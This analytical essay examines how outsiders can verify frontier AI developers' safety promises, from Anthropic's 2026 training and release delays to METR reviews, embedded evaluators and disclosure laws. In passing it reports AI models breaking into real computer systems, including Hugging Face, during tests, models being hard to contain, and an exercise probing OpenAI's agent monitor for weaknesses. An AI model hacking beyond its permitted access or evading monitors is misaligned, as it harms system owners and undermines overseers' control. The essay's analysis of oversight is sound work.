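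Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Outsiders can learn little from the number without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

The 14-day wait is the easiest step to get around, by accident or on purpose. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the wait applies after Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier", and it covers research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and someone also has to decide when training ends. If the 14 days start after the main training run, most of them could pass while the model is still too unfinished to be much use to researchers.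 An evaluator with access to the logs could catch this if Anthropic had defined the starting point beforehand.

### Whether a published trigger required any of this

None of Anthropic's published thresholds appears to have required these steps. Its research-acceleration determination earlier in November did not oblige it to stop training, and its two remaining duties to delay depend on facts about competitors that it admits it often won't have. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic had "recently decided" that its next generation of models would need better alignment and security than it had at the time. Anthropic set this condition itself and announced it together with the resulting delay.

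The release pause is more closely tied to a published promise. Since February, Anthropic has promised to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. If its classifiers were too weak to provide that protection for a new model, this promise might have required it to hold the model back. But in the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei described the missing standard as one "that we believe more capable models require", and Anthropic can set that standard wherever it thinks best.

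In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Semafor described the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. Anthropic used that flexibility in November, when it slowed down although no rule required it to. Outsiders could not have accused it of breaking a promise if it had started training on time, and they cannot do so if it starts in January with its security barely improved. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, raised this problem after the summer's pauses, when he asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes the steps as ones that "we hope to formalize over time".

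He also makes a broader conditional promise in the essay. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders would have no way of knowing whether this condition had been met, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

A voluntary delay can still be good evidence of sincerity if the developer gave something up.

### The date on which training would otherwise have begun

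A delay shows restraint only if training would otherwise have begun sooner:

restraint = actual start date − date training would have started without the safety decision

Outsiders may eventually learn the actual start date, but the date work would have started without a pause is hypothetical. Even the developer's own schedule is only a guide to that date, because large projects often run late.

Suppose a company plans to start training on 22 November, then announces a six-week delay for safety, to 3 January, but some of the chips it needs wouldn't have been working until 20 December anyway. The company has truthfully announced a 42-day delay, but the safety decision accounts for only the last 14 days. If the chips weren't due until 3 January, the decision would account for none of the delay, and the company would look just as responsible to outsiders.

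Anthropic gave only months, not exact dates. If the delay was exactly six weeks, the original start must have been between 20 and 30 November, because six weeks from any earlier date would end in December. A start on 1 November would have meant a delay of almost nine weeks. Amodei's "at least six weeks" allows for this, but the range of possible delays is wide.

He announced the November date on the last day of November. A forecast published in September would have been much better evidence, because Anthropic would have committed to a date before it had any delay to explain.

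### Computing supply, product timing and publicity

Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text.) The company would then use its chips for the later stages of training, as part of its normal cycle, and could call the gap before the next pretraining run a pause. Late chip deliveries would produce a similar gap. No public evidence rules out either explanation. An evaluator could test both by checking when Anthropic had reserved chips for the new run and how it used those chips in December.

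The delay could also have cost Anthropic less because it had already stopped releasing new frontier models until its classifiers improved. It had less reason to rush to train another model that it might not be able to sell.

The delay also came at a good time for publicity. Anthropic's shares had begun trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion. That day, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei's essay asked Congress for new laws, and a delay at his own company made that request more persuasive. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which might have given it another reason to slow down. Anthropic hadn't confirmed the rumours, and some experts thought they were overblown.

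Any of these could be true alongside a sincere concern for safety. Another commenter, Jacob Young, argued that an employee would expose Anthropic if it used the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead. The risk of exposure gives some protection against an outright lie, such as secretly pretraining the model in December, because many people would have to keep quiet. It gives much less protection against Anthropic generously describing a run that was already late as paused for safety. Few employees would know which reason had been decisive, and those who did might not think the description dishonest.

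Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly thinks that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced by circumstances in ways that aren't obvious. Outsiders can't yet tell with much confidence which of these describes the November delay.

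### What the share price can show

Investors have money at stake, so their reaction is a rough test of whether a pause was costly. Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. They should have fallen if investors thought the delay would hurt the company's profits and learned nothing else that morning.

But the essay also proposed restrictions on the whole industry, which could help a company that already has strong safeguards. It may also have reassured investors who were worried about an accident or the weekend's rumours. And the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, so nobody knew how large a normal daily movement was. Isolating the effect of the delay would require knowing how the shares would have moved if Amodei had published the same essay without the delay.

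The rise is still a reason to doubt that investors saw the delay as a major sacrifice. It doesn't show that the delay was fake, because real restraint can also be good for business. Amodei hopes it will be, and his "Race to the Top" relies on "market-like forces" to reward responsible companies so that others copy them. The better this works, the less outsiders can learn about a developer's sincerity from its restraint.

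Anthropic could also have lost ground to its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) presents a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland's group thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The estimate is so low because Anthropic didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks and use them in the run when it starts.

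The six-week delay got more press attention, but by the same model's estimates, the 14-day wait may have a larger effect if Anthropic keeps to it. If developers followed that wait throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland's group wants a far longer slowdown. Amodei has proposed a law requiring an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, so his company is testing a wait at most a quarter as long as he recommends.

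### Delays at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind earlier in 2026

Anthropic's delayed release of its Mythos models is easier to verify. On 7 April it said Mythos was too powerful to release to the public, after the model found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities in internal testing. It gave about 50 vetted cybersecurity partners access. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a version that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

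Outsiders knew much more about this delay than about the one in November. The model already existed and partners were using it, so Anthropic clearly had a product it could have offered more widely. The revenue it gave up is harder to estimate, because Anthropic might have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April, and announcing that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it. Still, the company held back a working model from wider release for nine weeks, which is better evidence of restraint than a change to a private training schedule.

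Anthropic doesn't appear to have been keeping a published promise with this delay either. It withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, but six weeks earlier, on 24 February, it had dropped its list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, which included sophisticated cyberattacks.

OpenAI's slowdown in August had a clearer link to a published threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that the company "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in a coming model called Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was concerned because of preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold in its framework, the level at which OpenAI must have adequate safeguards even during development. OpenAI was also concerned because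 its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July.

OpenAI's pause is probably closer to keeping a conditional promise than anything Anthropic announced in November. But OpenAI had found only that Astra might have crossed the threshold. The break-in alone could have prompted the pause, so outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would have done with only the test results.

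OpenAI was fairly specific about the scope of its pause, but outsiders learned about the restart only afterwards. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* says that the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI announced in October that training and internal use of its most advanced systems had already resumed.

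These accounts mention no comparable delay at Google DeepMind. In September, Nolan described Anthropic as the second leading lab, after OpenAI, to reveal a temporary training pause. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind attributed the leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement. It may have paused something privately, as Anthropic did in the summer, but outsiders have no reason to credit it with a pause nobody has reported.

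### What a checkable announcement would contain

In his September essay, Amodei conceded that even in reports of hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". (Ball (2026) quotes this in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.) The same is true of an announcement that a company has paused. A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to check it would include five things, shown here with invented details:

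- a start date: "The pause begins on 1 March", published before that day
- the scope: "We will not start any pretraining run above a stated amount of computing power, on our own chips or rented ones"
- the exceptions: "Evaluations, smaller experiments and further training of existing models will continue"
- a condition for ending: "The pause ends when an outside team with two weeks and full access to our network fails to copy the model's weights"
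- a named checker: "An outside evaluator will read our computing records each week and publish whether we have kept to these terms"

Anthropic's announcement had some of this. It named the activity and gave a reason and an approximate length. Amodei made it during the delay, which would let someone inside the company check the rest as it happened. But Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to start. METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside the company with "employee-like access", who would be obvious candidates to confirm the January start and what ran before it.

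The checker could see a developer's training dates and the size of its runs but publish only whether the developer had kept to the terms. This would address an objection developers might raise, that competitors would learn too much from those details. It would also avoid telling thieves when a valuable new model will exist.

Even all five would leave the original schedule unknown. A developer could fix this by giving the evaluator a dated plan for its next few models well before it considered delaying any of them. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan without revealing its contents. If the developer then announced a delay, the evaluator could compare the new date with the old one. A developer might fill its plan with unrealistically early dates so that every ordinary slip looked like restraint. The evaluator should therefore also compare the plan with chip orders and computing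 reservations, which cost money to make too early.

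## What outside reviewers and disclosure laws can establish

Outsiders can get most of the evidence they lack only from the developer. For example, an evaluator can compare a developer's launch plan with its chip orders only if the developer hands over both. How much a review can establish therefore depends on who chose the reviewer, what the reviewer saw, whether the developer could cut parts of the report or block it, and whether the reviewer could raise a problem nobody had asked about. These terms can differ a lot even when one organisation reviews the same company several times in a year.

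### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agrees with the conclusion but finds the report's evidence inadequate to establish it.

Anthropic's models had saturated most of its tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 49%. Anthropic also told staff on the form that it would use the survey to rule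 the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants first gave some other answer. Anthropic asked those five what they had meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants thought the chance was below 50% and one hadn't said.

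METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR's tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that it had. Outsiders could see much of this evidence without METR's access, which was more useful for showing how weak Anthropic's own argument was.

Anthropic planned to correct the report, so METR reviewed both the original and the expected revision. It published both reviews and told readers to rely on the first, so the mistake stays on record even after the correction.

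METR did this work under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact or veto the review, though Anthropic did neither. Even an unused veto can matter, because a reviewer who fears it may soften its criticism, and outsiders never see the reviews a company blocks. The second problem was smaller here because Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the work, that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none had appeared.

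The next risk report, in August, got a less thorough review of its section on the risk of models acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic again had a veto that it didn't use, and it requested no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

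A reviewer who sees only the report can find flaws in its reasoning but can't tell whether the company has described its evidence accurately. If METR had seen only the report in February, it would have read that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and would have had little reason to doubt it.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
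|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February research section, published 8 May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| Review of the August misalignment section, 20 October | The internal report | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
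| Two documents on research acceleration, 5 November | The private report, internal data and interviews with staff | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted the most from the work for which METR had the most access. A company has little to remove when a reviewer knows few of its secrets, so "No redactions" at the top of a review may mean only that the reviewer had limited access.

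The November terms were still an improvement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew where information was missing. As Brinsa notes, Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, although METR got more access than it had expected.

The terms for Mythos 5.1 were probably the weakest of the four. METR (2026) drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the result. METR disclosed this arrangement, but readers can't tell whether a given sentence came from METR or Anthropic.

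Delay also limits outside reviews. METR published a careful review of the February report about ten weeks after Anthropic adopted the policy that introduced such reports. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that neither the report nor the review covered.

### Evaluators inside the company

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He called this the key step in making any commitment about the pace of development verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it whatever its competitors did.

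Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, the team's six members have nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Boero reports that the company can't veto their conclusions (*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

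Dropping the veto removes the most direct way to suppress a bad finding, but the November redactions showed that a company can withhold a lot of evidence without blocking any conclusion.

Preparing for an outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer reads anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts, in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, its staff discovered a set that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this set led to the discovery of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

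Anthropic found the fourth incident without METR having to spot it, because gathering records for someone else showed Anthropic that its own account was incomplete. Regular access might lead to more discoveries like this. If an evaluator had asked in 2025 for the classifier logs from every platform, the request might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms months earlier, though only if the evaluator knew those platforms existed.

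Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. On independence, he cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that the research centre it works from also hosts some AI company employees. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

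This is a serious objection to relying on METR alone. But the ties haven't stopped METR from criticising Anthropic's evidence and contradicting its public account of research acceleration. They may affect smaller, less visible choices, such as which questions METR pursues or how much benefit of the doubt it gives. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

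Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The consulting firm Accenture doesn't clearly meet that standard, because it agreed in December 2025 to build a business group around selling Anthropic's products to its clients. Its evaluators may work separately from its salespeople, but outsiders would need to know how the two are kept apart.

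Gyges's objection about authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. A bank can't send its supervisors home, and they can demand records and order changes. METR is in Anthropic's offices because Anthropic invited it, and it couldn't stop the company from ending the arrangement, though the public would probably notice and that would be embarrassing. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators. If the law also gave them a right to stay and to see records, it would answer much of this objection.

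Staffing may be the tightest limit. METR's study of research acceleration took the equivalent of two and a half people working for eleven weeks, and it covered one threshold at one company. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take about eleven full-time people, not counting any work on biological weapons or hacking. Money may not be the main obstacle, since METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. But *The situation we are in* quotes a statement, apparently from METR staff, that describes METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development.

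More evaluators wouldn't settle every question either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that people talk about auditing as if the science were further along than it is. An auditor needs a standard claim and a settled method for checking it, and companies seldom make standard claims about whether they might lose control of a model. An evaluator with the logs can confirm when pretraining began, but may be able to offer only a second opinion on whether a model's alignment is good enough for the company to continue.

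Access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds more secrets is a more attractive target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident. Developers can fairly cite this risk as a reason to limit access, but they also have an interest in exaggerating it.

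### What the other developers have accepted

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), under the accord each company should have controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

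The Accord commits five of Anthropic's competitors and suppliers to some form of outside assessment, which is more than most had promised before. But the auditor may report privately to the board, and Mascellino's account mentions no duty to publish, no minimum access and no requirement to check promises to pause. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it creates no legal obligations. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

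Some of these companies had already admitted reviewers for limited periods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot in February and March. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, but METR could publish a company's non-public information only with that company's approval. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published the results of three weeks spent attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

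A month-long pilot can show that a company will give outsiders access it agreed to in advance, but not what the company did outside that month. METR's dated list of updates from 2026 includes six assessments of Anthropic's models, reports or monitoring, two of OpenAI's and none devoted to Google's. The list is incomplete, and METR may have approached Google about doing more. Still, outsiders know less about Google DeepMind's conduct than about the other two companies', so the shortage of published criticism doesn't show that its record is clean.

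Government testers are another possible source of evidence. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the three companies agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before release. A presidential order in June set up a broader collaboration, which is also voluntary. Fortune (2026) reports that Trump had cancelled the signing of an earlier version in May and said he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. Government testers don't depend on developers for business, and they can use classified knowledge about weapons. But unless they publish their results, the public learns only that a test took place.

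### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within thirty days.

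The law also requires large developers to give the state some information that the public can't see. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymized annual summary, but it will probably be too general to show whether a particular developer kept a particular promise.

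A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. A regulator who later investigates whether a company knew it had crossed a threshold could check the original text.

Only the state's attorney general can seek the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Someone who thinks OpenAI broke its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex can complain publicly but can't sue under this law to find out. The penalty is also small for the largest developers: Anthropic's share offering in November raised 81,000 times the maximum for one violation. An official finding that a company broke its word might hurt it more than the fine, since customers and investors could no longer dismiss the accusation as a dispute between activists and the company.

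California's SB 53 may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet the state's requirements, and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Zhu found that the compliance framework's promise to explain material changes follows the wording of the statute almost exactly. If the legal duty covers only that framework, Anthropic could break a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without breaching the framework. Commentators who quote the Responsible Scaling Policy and then cite SB 53 may be citing a penalty that doesn't apply to the promise they quote.

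A second provision of SB 53 may help with this, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, unless the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban applies no matter which document contains the statement, and it might cover even a statement that is literally true. For example, Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two, when one of its private indicators stood at 1.97. Someone could argue that this was misleading, though Anthropic could reply that it had honestly reported its central estimate.

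### Following a framework and having a good one

A law can require a developer to follow its own framework without requiring that the framework be adequate. A developer that has written only that it "may" stop training can continue without breaking its framework. California's law requires frameworks to address certain subjects, such as thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors, but developers decide how dangerous a model must be before they act.

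The duty to follow one's framework therefore gives lawyers a reason to take firm promises out of it. This may be one cause of the weakening Zhu measured, although several revisions came before the law took effect. The duty to publish gives developers a reason to keep firm promises, since a vague framework is embarrassing, but they have been willing to accept that embarrassment.

New York's legislature passed a more demanding rule in June 2025. Its RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own frameworks contained. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

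The amended RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet provide evidence about what developers did in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an oversight office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers and so has some experience of supervising companies that are reluctant to share their records.

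The European Union goes furthest towards judging whether developers' safeguards are adequate. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must keep a changelog of how and why they changed their framework, and give the EU's AI Office the updated text within five business days of confirming it. The office can judge for itself whether the measures are good enough. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these developers with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

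When the Code opened for signature in 2025, Meta refused to sign and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the AI Act's requirements, but has to show compliance in some other way. Signatories give the AI Office the full text of their documents but can publish a summary, so the public sees less than the office does.

The deadlines matter when a revision comes just before a release. Neither rule applied in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed its security standard on the 14th and released Claude Opus 4 on the 22nd. If both had applied, and Anthropic had confirmed the change on the day it took effect, the AI Office would have had the new text by 21 May, one day before the release. California's deadline for a justification would have been 13 June. Anthropic published the change immediately, but a less open company could have waited until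 three weeks after the release to tell the public and still complied with the Californian rule.

Congress may override the state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from negligence lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, and thinks Congress should override state laws on frontier AI only in the narrowest areas that a federal law already covers. Private lawsuits would be a valuable source of evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over internal records that no framework requires it to publish.

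### Why investors may learn more than the public

Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research before it said so in any safety document. The law gives companies a strong reason to keep investors better informed than the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, was wrong or misleading about something important. They generally don't have to show that the company meant to deceive. Even a true statement can be grounds for a suit if the company left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading.

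A company that admits in a safety report that its model is close to a threshold invites criticism and perhaps new obligations. In a prospectus, leaving that out is usually the greater legal risk. Anthropic rewrote its paragraph on the threshold twice in the fifteen days after it first filed, whereas its next risk report isn't due until February 2027.

Filings also make revisions easier to track. The Securities and Exchange Commission keeps dated copies on its own website, so a company can't replace a file under the same name, as Meta did with version 1.1 of its framework. Outsiders could therefore compare Anthropic's successive paragraphs word by word.

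But securities law protects investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to the public only if it might also affect the value of its shares. Meeting the research threshold plainly mattered to people buying Anthropic's shares. The same event at Google DeepMind might seem less important to shareholders of Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, and a private company does not have to file such disclosures. The pressure on Anthropic to disclose may also ease after its offering, because a listed company reports mainly every quarter and American law imposes no general duty to disclose every important development in between.

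### What employees can add

Employees often know about a problem before a reviewer or an investor does. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

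OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. Six days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models. The Axios report is therefore some evidence that concern inside the company came before the announcement and wasn't invented for it. It doesn't show that the concern caused the pause, since Anthropic might have already decided to pause.

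The report is much weaker evidence about thresholds. No company's trigger is worded as "hard to control", and outsiders don't know how many people Axios spoke to, which tests they had seen or whether they worked on safety. Employees who talk to reporters may also be more worried than those who don't. Anthropic's February survey probably errs in the other direction, because its wording and follow-up could have nudged staff towards reassuring answers, so neither source gives a fair sample of what employees think.

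California's SB 53 gives some employees a safer way to report concerns than going to the press. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their report.

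An engineer who discovers a problem outside those duties gets less protection from this law, although California has broader protections for workers who report illegal conduct. The law also doesn't protect a leak to Axios in the same way. Employees are therefore best protected when they report to officials, who may keep the reports confidential, and they take a larger personal risk when they inform the public. Anthropic employees who can read the unredacted risk reports would probably decide whether to speak up about a misleading public version based on what they expect to happen to them afterwards.

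The table sets these sources against the four questions an outsider has to answer about a commitment.

| Source | Is the developer able and willing to act? | Did a model reach the trigger? | Did the wording change? | Did the developer do what it promised? | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of a written report | Little evidence | Tests the argument but not the data | Little beyond comparing texts | Only as the developer describes it | Access: the reviewer knows what the developer wrote down |
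| Embedded evaluators | Plans, budgets and staffing | Raw results and records | Drafts dated against test results | Logs of training and safeguards | Access: the developer can end the arrangement |
| Government testing | Little evidence | Strong for the dangers tested | None | Some evidence about safeguards | Confidentiality: the public may not see the results |
| Disclosure laws | Published frameworks | Private risk summaries and incident reports | Reasons for material changes, without a full list | Official findings, if a regulator acts | Delay: a model may be in use before the reasons appear |
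| Securities filings | Spending and stated risks | Strong if investors would care | Dated copies the company can't replace | Only where it matters to investors | Delay: after an offering, most news waits for the next quarter |
| Employees | Attitudes and internal disputes | Early warnings, seldom proof | Motives for a change | Breaches that staff have seen | Cost: speaking up can end a career |
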